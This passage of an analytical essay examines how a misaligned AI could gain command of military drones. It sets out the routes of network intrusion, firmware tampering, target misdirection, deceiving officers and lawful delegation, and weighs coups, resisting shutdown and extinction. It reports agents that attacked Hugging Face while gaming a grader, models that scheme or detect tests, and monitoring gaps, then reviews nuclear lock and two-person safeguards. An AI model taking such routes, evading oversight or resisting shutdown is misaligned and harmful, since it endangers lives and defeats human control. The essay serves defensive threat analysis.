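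### How the shares might change

For America's small drones, the usable force is probably below 900 today. An ordinary FPV drone takes its commands from a pilot's hand controller a few kilometres away, so an intruder in a distant headquarters cannot fly it. If the network could reach only 1 percent of the 6,000 armed drones in the crated case, the usable force would be 18. MeriTalk reports that the Army can currently operate drones at platoon level but has not yet qualified pilots in every squad.

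That protection exists because the drones are still immature, and the Pentagon is paying companies to develop them further. Travis Metz, who manages Drone Dominance, told the hearing that operators were "on the loop" all the time, but also that the second round would reward drones that a pilot doesn't have to fly continuously. One of the winners, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target that an operator has picked, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). The operator's only remaining task in the attack is then to pick the target, which software could also do.

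The range share is also rising. In the first round, one test was to hit a target 10 kilometres away. In the second, the distance was 15 kilometres, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. If targets were spread evenly, each drone could then reach 2.25 times as many, because area grows with the square of range. Shahed-type drones fly hundreds of kilometres or more, so their r could be close to 1 in most countries.

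ExecutiveGov reports that each company in the second round had to supply 120 drones with weapon payloads fitted. Manufacturers can evidently deliver armed drones, so the army can choose whether to store them armed. The Senate Appropriations Committee also lists "low-cost containerized munitions" among the new weapons it wants to fund, but does not specify how ready to fire they would be.

The formula counts only drones that need no further human work, which is an important gap because an AI that could forge orders might get soldiers to do that work. A thousand soldiers who each unpacked and armed ten drones a day would add 10,000 to the usable force every day, believing they were preparing for an exercise or a real war. Storing drones in crates would then delay the AI but not stop it. The delay would still be useful, because a thousand people would have time to question the order and one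 of them might call a superior.

### Disabling a government

The easiest way for an AI to gain power with drones would be to disable the government. In its study of AI-enabled coups, Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, each of several hundred soldiers, when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. By that comparison, 900 drones might seem enough.

Suppose a government depends on 100 key people and sites, and each drone has a 30 percent chance of hitting its target. Sending nine drones at each target would give a 96 percent chance of hitting it (1 − 0.7⁹). On average, about four of the 100 would survive, and more if fog or a jammer stopped many drones at once. A country with a clear line of succession needs only one survivor who can lawfully take over and whom the army will obey.

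The 900 drones would also have to be close enough to the government to take part. The table counts any drone near a target that matters, and most of those targets are far from the capital. If only 2 percent of the reachable drones were close enough, that would be 60 of the 3,000 in the crated case and over 4,000 in the container case.

A bigger difference between drones and battalions is that soldiers can occupy a television station, guard prisoners and persuade other soldiers to join them, while drones can only watch, threaten and destroy. A few battalions are enough for a coup when everyone else stays in barracks, either out of sympathy or because they expect the plotters to win. Officers seem unlikely to stand aside for an AI they know is attacking their own government, but they might if they didn't know who was attacking, or if the AI acted through a general they were used to obeying.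 Drones would make such a coup easier, but the AI would still need human allies or a great deal of confusion.

### Resisting shutdown

An AI might have a narrower aim than governing people, which is to keep them from switching it off. It would only have to deter them, for example by threatening a city or by attacking anyone who approached the data centre where it runs. The zone of constant drone attack along Ukraine's front line suggests that drones are well suited to the second task.

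A usurper would have difficulty holding people off for long. If it had 900 drones and used up 50 a day, it would run out in 18 days. Even unused drones need people to maintain them, and a data centre needs electricity from outside, so the owner could wait or cut the power.

A threat against a city would also work only if the drones could still attack after the AI was gone. Drones under positive control could not, so shutting down the AI would end the threat, as long as no copy of it was running elsewhere. The threat would be much more credible if the drones kept following their last orders.

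### Defeating a state

Defeating a whole country's armed forces would take far more drones. Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Korea Times, yet neither Russia nor Ukraine has defeated the other after years of fighting and millions of drones. A country that builds 3 million drones a year would produce the 109,000 in the container case in about two weeks.

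Surprise would make those two weeks much worse than two ordinary weeks of war, because the owner's aircraft, fuel and commanders would be exposed. But the usurper would then need more drones, which come from factories that rely on many workers and on suppliers in other countries. A senator at the hearing said that only one American company makes drone motors. The usurper might keep production going by seizing the factories or forcing people to work, but it would need to control territory to do that, which is much of what defeating a state means.

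### Extinction

Drone stockpiles are poorly suited to killing everyone. If all 109,000 drones reached their targets and each killed ten people, which is implausibly many, about 1.1 million people would die. This would be one of the worst massacres in history, but it would kill about one person in 7,500 worldwide. The rest of humanity lives in millions of towns and villages, most out of range of any military drone, and people scatter once they know they are targets.

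Drones could contribute to extinction indirectly, by helping an AI take over a powerful country. The AI might then control that country's nuclear weapons, laboratories and factories, and have years in which nobody could switch it off. The probability of extinction would depend mostly on what the AI did in those years.

### Would a capable AI need the weapons?

One objection is that an AI able to capture an arsenal could do something more effective instead. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would not need to be much cleverer than people to defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By his estimate, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Those copies could make money, win over or threaten human allies, and set up a headquarters on property that officially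 belonged to people, where they could build up a force of their own. If Karnofsky is right, securing the army's drones would not remove the main danger.

The best reply is that existing weapons would save the AI time, because capturing a stockpile could take hours. Drone Dominance gives some idea of how long building one would take. Its suppliers had a willing government customer, public money and legal access to factories, and after more than five months they had delivered 13,440 drones. An AI that built its own force would have to buy motors, batteries and explosives by the thousand without making anyone suspicious. It could go faster by using Chinese parts, as Ukraine and Russia do, but it would still need months and many helpers, any of whom might talk.

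Seizing an army's weapons would be fast, but it would reveal that the AI was hostile. An AI that expected to grow stronger undisturbed would do better to wait. The stockpile is most useful to an AI that cannot wait, perhaps because its developers are about to retrain it or a rival system is about to overtake it, and to one that can break into a command network but cannot yet run a secret arms industry. Nobody knows how long AI systems will remain in that range of ability. If they pass through it in a few weeks, securing stockpiles would do little about the danger Karnofsky describes. Securing them could do more if the period lasts several years, since the Pentagon plans to buy most of its drones and connect them during those years.

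## How command of the weapons could pass to an AI

A misaligned AI could take command of weapons in five ways. It could break into the command network from outside, or corrupt the software that suppliers install on the weapons. If it already helped choose targets or steer drones, it could misuse that role. It could deceive the people entitled to give orders. Or the weapons' owner could lawfully put it in charge and discover only later that its aims were wrong. Each route would leave different signs, and different people would be able to stop it.

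### Intrusion from outside

An intruder needs a path, however indirect, from a computer it controls to the machines that send orders. It also has to get the weapons to accept its orders. If every drone checks orders for a cryptographic signature, the intruder must steal a signing key or take over a machine that is authorized to sign. If the drones rely on a ground station to do that check, taking over the ground station is enough. The intruder has to do all this before anyone cuts the connection.

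The network's security staff or whoever manages the keys could block an intrusion, as could the AI's developer if the AI still runs on the developer's computers. They would look for logins at odd hours, accounts that suddenly gain privileges, and traffic between machines that don't normally communicate.

States have lost drones to adversaries before, though it is often unclear how. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. Iran said its electronic-warfare specialists had taken control of the aircraft and brought it down. American officials said it had malfunctioned, and no public evidence has settled the dispute. Even if Iran's account is true, capturing one unarmed aircraft is a much smaller feat than sending orders to thousands of armed ones.

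The best public evidence on whether an AI could carry out an intrusion alone comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A later version did better, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

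That network had no active defenders. A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
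|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78), which is high enough to worry the owner of any similar network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so an attacker could afford to try many networks.

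The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake let them start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any login. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI. A team that could spot and isolate an intruder within a few hours might well have stopped the median run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

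Haigh expects models with similar hacking ability and publicly downloadable weights to appear during 2027. A developer could block an intrusion by monitoring or shutting down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can do neither to a copy running elsewhere.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Unlike AISI's models, which were told to attack, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026 without any such instruction. OpenAI was testing them on hacking problems, some of them impossible, and the agents looked for ways to trick the automated grader. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how this search led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*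 (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents were apparently trying to do well on a test. An AI might therefore attack a command network because the network stands in the way of some ordinary goal, even if the AI has no interest in ruling a country.

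The incident also shows that an intrusion can leave many signs and still go unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. METR's investigators had so much material to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. An army that had lost control of its drones might need the same kind of help, and would have hours to investigate instead of weeks.

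*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), mentions that misaligned agents have also tried to hack government websites. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites. Probing a website does not give an agent control of the systems behind it, let alone control of a weapon.

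Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate is an informed judgement about where AI is heading, and nobody can measure that distance. The agents had no weapons, but the incident is a counterexample to the common objection that AI systems attack only when people tell them to.

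### Suppliers and software updates

An AI without direct access to the drones might still be able to tamper with their software. Manufacturers load each drone with *firmware*, the built-in software that runs its motors, radio and camera, and later send updates. The AI would have to get a harmful change into this code and get the supplier or the army to approve it as genuine. The change would then have to stay hidden through testing, until a chosen time, place or signal triggered it.

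One bad update could affect every drone of the same type. The estimate of usable force mostly excluded drones in crates, but the update could affect those too once soldiers had installed it, unpacked the drones and armed them. But if the AI could not communicate with the drones afterwards, it would have to write its whole plan into the code in advance, without knowing how the owner would respond.

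Several groups could stop a bad update, including the engineers who review the code, the office that signs it, and a test unit that flies a few drones with each new version. An altered update also leaves better evidence than an intrusion, since anyone with access can compare the software on a drone with the version the engineers approved. But the comparison won't reveal a harmful change that the engineers approved without understanding it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI wrote more than 90 percent of newly merged code at Anthropic by November 2026. They also quote an AI company's admission that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Drone makers may depend less on AI than an AI company does, but they have similar reasons to save engineers' time.

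In July 2025, the developers of modified firmware that Russian forces load onto Chinese-made civilian drones said that hackers had broken into the servers that distribute it. No public account shows that the hackers flew any of the drones. But the case shows that many drones can depend on a few servers outside the army's own command network.

In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a hacking exercise in an environment simulated entirely by other language models. The model made unauthorised attacks on simulated suppliers, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The test measured what the model attempts with OpenAI's filters against such attacks turned off, and those filters might stop many of the attempts. A model might also behave differently if it worked out that the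 environment was fake.

### Misdirection by an AI that already has a role

Armies already let AI systems influence which targets they attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of military AI covering 2019 to 2024. The table lists America's Project Maven and Israel's Lavender as deployed systems for command and targeting, and Hivemind, the autopilot now going onto America's LUCAS drones, as software that coordinates swarms.

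To cause an attack, a misaligned AI that recommends targets would need people to act on its recommendations without checking the targets independently. It would usually also need a war or an alert, because a false entry in a target database doesn't trigger a launch in peacetime. Software that steers a swarm is less constrained, because it may be the only thing controlling where the drones go once they are in the air.

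The officer who approves a strike can stop misdirection by an AI only with another source of information, such as the original images or a report from soldiers near the target. Simmons-Edler and Lushenko's paper lists the risks that commanders will defer to faulty AI advice and that a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests will misidentify them in deserts. Deliberate misdirection by a misaligned AI could be mistaken for ordinary errors like these.

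Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are accidental errors and 10 are deliberate ones. An auditor who checks 50 recommendations at random has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one deliberate error, and it will look like the accidental ones. The best sign of deliberate error would be a pattern, such as errors that all weaken the same friendly unit. The owner might already have carried out many of the strikes by the time enough errors had built up to show a pattern.

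The US Army is planning to use AI agents for hacking. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command sent to possible contractors for a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets in an adversary's computer systems. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle this was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems had already attacked systems they were not meant to target.

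The programme is at an early stage and targets the enemy's computers, not America's drones. But if one of its agents were misaligned, it would already have hacking tools and permission to use them. Security staff would also find an attack harder to recognise, because the agent's job would be to break into networks.

### Deceiving the people who hold authority

An AI could get a valid launch order by persuading an officer with the authority to give one. It might forge a warning that enemy missiles were on the way, imitate a superior's voice, or falsely report that the government had fallen and that a certain general was now in command. The officer would then use genuine keys, so drones that were working correctly would accept the order.

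For this to work, the AI must control most of what the officer sees and hears for as long as the decision takes. It also helps if the officer believes there is no time to check. Anyone who receives the order can spoil the plan by asking someone through a channel the AI does not control. If an order passed through 20 people, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of checking, the chance that nobody checked would be about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). That chance would be higher if all 20 got their information from the same screens, because whatever reassured one would probably reassure the rest.

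Research on ordinary coups suggests that beliefs about who will win matter more than the number of troops on each side. In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's work on the subject, describes Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's account, soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath, so they support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the generals are behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes true, because the military comes to expect the plotters to win and supports them.

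Davidson suggests that secret control of 10 percent of an automated force could be enough to seize power, if the other 90 percent responded to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. People also tend to wait when they are unsure. An AI in a command network could exploit this by telling each unit that the others had accepted the new orders, without having to seize a radio station to broadcast the claim. Loyal soldiers might then spend the important hours trying to find out whom to fight instead of fighting back, which weakens one reason for doubting that captured drones could topple a government.

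Deception leaves signs, since reports from different places contradict each other and people remember what someone told them. But those people could take many hours to compare what they heard.

### Lawful delegation

The owner might give the AI authority over the weapons. A government worried about the speed of an enemy's attack could allow software to launch interceptors, later let it choose ground targets, and finally remove the officer who had been approving its decisions. If the software then turned out to be misaligned, it would already have command of the weapons without having stolen them or forged an order.

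For a misaligned AI to gain command of the weapons, it must pass its tests, and the owner must trust the results enough to remove the human check. The worry is that the AI may be *scheming*, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A scheming AI would have a good reason to behave well until the force it could use was large enough to achieve those goals.

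There is already evidence that tests can fail in this way. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

AI companies are delegating research to their own models. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all records. Companies have delegated decisions less than any other part of the work, and people still approve the most consequential ones. Armies may well be slower to delegate, since they have laws and habits of command that software companies lack. But they face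 the same pressure, because requiring a person to approve every step causes delays during which an enemy may act.

An AI agent with accounts and permissions like an employee's is a kind of *insider*, meaning that its access is legitimate. Armies commonly guard against human insiders by requiring two people for a dangerous act, because two people are unlikely to both be traitors. Having one copy of a model check another may add little protection, since both copies are likely to share the same fault.

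Delegation leaves almost no sign apart from the document authorising it. The officials asked to sign that document can block the delegation by refusing. Once they have signed, only someone who can still withdraw the authority can stop it. Delegation can also happen without a document. If officers no longer reject any of the software's recommendations, the software is making the decisions, whether because its recommendations are excellent or because the officers have stopped reading them.

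### Forethought's four paths to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a person or small group could use military AI to seize a country. It assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as hacking and strategy. Three of its four paths to a coup also require armed forces to have widely deployed autonomous systems that can fully replace soldiers. The paths are different when an AI, rather than a person or group, is seizing power.

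| Path | A human usurper | An AI usurper |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Gives orders to weapons that obey one leader | Must deceive or impersonate that leader |
| Secret loyalties | Calls on AI systems that covertly serve the usurper | Pursues its own hidden aim, which nobody need have put there |
| Hacking | Uses superior AI to seize or disable the army's systems | Does the hacking itself |
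| Rapid, secret build-up | Has AI and robots build a private force | Must obtain factories and money without a legal owner's rights |

An AI could take command of the weapons by hacking in almost the same way people could. Forethought worries that a few people might have exclusive access to the best hacking AI, but an AI hacking for itself would not need such access. Forethought also points out that if one AI project designs most of an army's systems, they may share the same vulnerabilities, so a person or an AI that discovered one could break into many of them.

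A flawed command structure helps an AI less directly, since an AI holds no office and cannot claim to be commander-in-chief. But if all the weapons obey one person, the AI has only one person to deceive and one set of credentials to steal. Arrangements that prevent a president from ordering a coup alone would therefore also make a takeover by an AI harder.

The analysis of secret loyalties also applies to misaligned AI, with two important differences. Forethought recommends that auditors examine a model's training data and code for signs of tampering, but they would find none if the model acquired its aims by accident. On the other hand, misaligned systems from different developers might have different aims and get in each other's way, whereas systems secretly loyal to one person would all work for that person. Copies of one model are more likely to cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

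Forethought describes how AI systems inside a company could pass hidden loyalties to the models they help build, until one of those models reaches the army. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same process with unintended aims in place of hidden loyalties, and call it a "misalignment cycle". The army's tests would come at the end of this process, when the model might already be good at passing them.

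The rapid build-up path involves making new weapons rather than capturing a stockpile. Forethought expects advanced AI and robots to make it much easier to build a secret arms industry, which would strengthen Karnofsky's case that a capable AI could do without the army's weapons.

Forethought also describes how a human coup could become an AI coup. People might seize power with AI systems that only appear to obey them, and rule until those systems took power for themselves. In that case the AI would not have to capture the weapons, because the plotters would already have done so.

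### The gap between these cases and control of a weapon

No AI took command of a weapon in any of these cases. AISI's models broke into simulated company networks, and OpenAI's agents attacked a software company. To control a drone, an AI would usually have to cross from ordinary computers to a military network that may not be connected to the internet, then get past separate keys and radio links. Many small drones are still flown with a hand controller from a few kilometres away, and a soldier may have to fit the warhead.

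Isolated networks still receive updates and data from elsewhere, and maintenance computers still connect to them. The Pentagon also wants its drones to share more software. The barrier between office computers and physical machinery looks weaker than it did in April, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the office part of the network. The later version completed that range too, according to The Decoder. Neither range had a security team watching it.

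The most useful new evidence would come from tests on a copy of a real drone command network, with its usual keys, dummy drones and a working security team. Testers could let capable AI models attack it and record how often a drone accepts an order from one, and how long the security team takes to notice. Mathur reports that AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. An army would need to test from both too, because an AI insider would start inside the network.

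That exercise would reveal little about misdirection or deception, which depend on people. An army could test those by slipping false targets and orders into exercises and counting how many its officers reject. It could also list every AI system with an account on the command network and record what each can do without approval. The list might be the easiest evidence to collect, and it would show how much authority the army had already delegated to AI.

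If models failed in all 30 trial attacks, their true success rate could still be almost 10 percent per attempt. An attacker with a 5 percent chance per attempt would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, if no one noticed the earlier failures. If the security team caught half of the failed attempts and permanently shut the attacker out the first time it caught one, that chance would fall to about 10 percent. The detection rate for failed attacks may therefore matter as much as the success rate.

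## How nuclear weapons have been kept from unauthorised use

Armies have hardly begun to test their networks against AI intruders, but nuclear planners have spent eighty years guarding their weapons against thieves, rogue crews, accidents and false orders. Much of what they learned concerns keys, codes and insiders, which an AI trying to take over an arsenal would also have to deal with. The United States, whose record is worse than most people would guess, has published the most about its own practice.

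### Civilian custody and its erosion

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), rather than the military, though the president could direct the AEC to hand some over. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the military was planning for atomic war without any live bombs, and could not even practise with empty casings because nobody could look at one without a full FBI investigation. This mattered little in 1947, when the United States had fissile material for 13 bombs and would have needed weeks to launch an atomic attack.

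The design of early bombs made civilian custody workable. The core, the fissile metal that produces the nuclear explosion, was a separate part, and without it a bomb could produce only a conventional explosion. President Truman could therefore lend the military the rest of the bomb while the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept the cores. In 1950 he gave the military 90 bombs without cores for training. Later that year he sent others to England, Guam and a few aircraft carriers, while their cores stayed in the United States, ready to be flown out quickly.

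In April 1951 President Truman transferred some complete weapons to the military without first consulting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its chairman regarded this as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve, according to a short history forwarded in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961). In 1953 President Eisenhower gave the military enough nuclear cores to match its weapon assemblies. In 1956 he agreed that the whole stockpile would pass to the military automatically in an emergency, even one declared by military commanders themselves. By 1959 he had given the military full control of every weapon outside the AEC's own stores.

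When Eisenhower took office, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear bombs, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, the country had about 18,000, and the military held 90 percent of them. The AEC's stockpile had grown from fewer than 1,000 weapons to up to 1,800, but its share fell because nearly all the new weapons went to the armed forces.

Wellerstein attributes the end of civilian custody to several changes rather than a single decision. Fear of a surprise attack made speed more important, later members of the Atomic Energy Commission fought less hard than the first ones to keep custody, and new bombs were built with their cores sealed inside. He gives the engineering limited weight, since designers could have kept the cores removable if anyone had insisted. An official watching for one big decision to give up control would have missed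 the loss of civilian custody.

The AEC also lost an argument over whether crews should train with real weapons. It wanted them to use dummies because it feared an accidental nuclear explosion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that crews needed real weapons to stay ready, and Eisenhower sided with the military in November 1960.

### The 1960 inspection in Europe

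By then many American weapons were in Europe, some of them on aircraft and missiles that allied forces operated. The law required Americans to keep possession of the warheads. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries to check whether Americans were doing so.

Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised the committee. In the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, he recalls asking a young American sentry what he would do if German pilots ran to their aircraft and prepared to take off without permission. The sentry wasn't sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot the bombs.

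In February 1961 Chet Holifield sent the findings to the new president, John F. Kennedy, and called the custody system "fictional" in his letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961). The following year he told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that one base had depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach its commander in Paris. In April 1962, American custodians at Air Force sites still did not control who entered the fenced areas around the weapons, and expected allied soldiers to deal with intruders.

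Agnew suggested putting an electronic lock on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. Allied forces could then keep the weapons close at hand, but a saboteur or a group of mutinous officers who seized one could not set it off. Holifield called a seizure by mutinous officers a "Colonel's Revolt".

### The order to fit locks

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, worked out what such locks might achieve. His advice accompanies the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), the order also known as NSAM 160. He listed four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

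1. Stop one deranged person from setting off a weapon.
2. Satisfy the law and the politics of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make weapons useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized them.

Existing precautions had partly achieved the first aim, and Wiesner thought the available locks would probably achieve the rest of it. He also thought they would deter the troops described in the third aim. He did not think they could fully achieve the fourth, because captors with enough time might get round the lock. Fully achieving it would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it, and he recommended research on one.

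Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for fitting weapons with these locks, the first permissive action links (PALs). The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered only Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off. The most expensive, at about $23 million, covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. Kennedy chose the most expensive on 6 June 1962. Wiesner expected the work to take until August 1964, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it the highest national priority.

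### Why the military resisted

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the military's case to Holifield's committee. He accepted locks where foreign soldiers could reach the weapons. But he said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. The committee, whose inspection had started the programme, partly agreed with him. Holifield thought locks were unnecessary on weapons aboard American ships.

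When coded switches were added to the Air Force's own missiles and bombers in the 1970s, the service saw them as an insult to its people, according to Schlosser's *Almost Everything in “Dr. Strangelove” Was True*.

In *Guarding the Guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver follows the larger dispute between civilian leaders and military officers. He calls the civilians' side *assertive control*, in which political leaders rely on their own custody, rules and devices instead of trusting officers to use delegated power well. An earlier study by Peter Stein and Feaver, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), traced how the locks developed.

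The locks won acceptance in Europe partly because a lock on each weapon let the Pentagon risk keeping small nuclear weapons near West Germany's border. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, explains that NATO planned to use these weapons to stop a Soviet invasion. They had to be near the border, where Soviet troops might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. Bellovin argues that Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to back the locks as protection against America's own generals.

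Wiesner had also made the idea easier to accept by pointing out that commanders at any level could hold the codes. In an emergency, they could even give a code to the American custodian beside the weapon. That would make the weapon as ready to use as it was before codes were required, but it would remove most of the protection, since a thief would need only to capture the custodian.

Until Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, Royal Air Force crews armed them with a key much like the one for a bicycle lock and needed no code from anyone else. The crews of Britain's missile submarines can also launch without a code from London. The Royal Navy successfully opposed requiring one, arguing that nobody should suggest its officers might defy their orders and that an attack on London could kill everyone who held the codes. No British crew has ever launched a nuclear weapon without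 permission, but only a few hundred officers have ever been in a position to try, so this is weak evidence about what a larger force would do.

### How the barriers work

American practice combines several barriers, and each deals with a different threat.

| Barrier | Main threat it answers | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock in the weapon | A thief, or a crew without the code | Anyone who has the code |
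| Flight sensors | An accident on the ground | A real launch, whoever ordered it |
| Strong link and weak link | Fire, crash or lightning | A person who arms the weapon correctly |
| Two-person rule | One rogue insider | Two people who conspire |
| Sealed authenticator | A false order | An order from someone with the real codes |
| Personnel screening | A disloyal or unstable insider | Someone who hides it well |
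| Separate storage | A thief, a rogue crew or an accident | An order to bring the parts together |

None of the seven would stop a genuine order from a commander whom a false warning had fooled.

**Coded locks.** The earliest PALs used codes of three or four digits. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and a thief who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later locks had six digits and stopped accepting codes after a few wrong attempts. The most advanced known type has twelve digits and disables the weapon after repeated failures. For a random code of n digits and a limit of k attempts, the chance of guessing it is

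P = k / 10ⁿ.

The number of attempts that real locks allow is secret. If a lock allowed five, a thief's chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 2,000 with four digits, 1 in 200,000 with six, and 1 in 200 billion with twelve. Limiting attempts doesn't help if the thief finds the code written down in the same building.

Bellovin distinguishes a permissive action link (PAL), which is inside the weapon's tamper-resistant casing, from controls on the missile or aircraft that carries the weapon. Somebody who removed a warhead from its missile would get away from the missile's controls but would still have to defeat the PAL, which one weapons designer suggested would be very difficult.

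An environmental sensing device lets a warhead arm only after detecting the conditions of a real flight in the right order. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration, a period of free fall, and then the deceleration and heat of re-entering the atmosphere. A warhead that falls off a lorry undergoes only a brief drop. The device was designed to prevent accidental detonation. Bellovin warns that a determined person might imitate the sensor signals, because they come from outside the protected casing.

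**Strong links and weak links.** Lightning or a burning aircraft could send stray electricity into a weapon's firing circuit. American designers dealt with this in three steps:

1. A barrier encloses the firing electronics and keeps out electricity, heat and shock.
2. The only way through is a switch called the strong link, which stays open until it receives a particular pattern of signals.
3. Beside it is a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that breaks under less heat or force than the strong link. It might be a capacitor that fails at a certain temperature.

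In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong link does, making the weapon inoperable. The two have to be close together, or the fire might reach the strong link first.

The signal pattern is long enough that it is very unlikely to occur by chance. One type of strong link needs 24 signals, each one of two kinds, so a random sequence has about a 1 in 17 million (2²⁴) chance of matching. Another type needs 47 signals. The B61 bomb has two strong links in series. The first closes only when it receives a signal that a person intends to use the bomb, and the second can receive its signal, which indicates a correct flight path, only after the first has closed. The patterns were never secret, because they were meant to protect against lightning rather than against people.

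Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that controls it. At a Minuteman base, where nuclear missiles stand in underground silos, a two-person crew receives the launch order. The crew members open a safe with two locks, take out a sealed packet called an authenticator, and compare the code inside with the one in the order. If they agree that the codes match, they turn their keys at the same time. A crew in another launch centre must do the same before the missiles will launch. On an American missile submarine, the captain and the second-in-command must both accept the order, and the combination to the safe that holds a key needed for launch arrives with the order.

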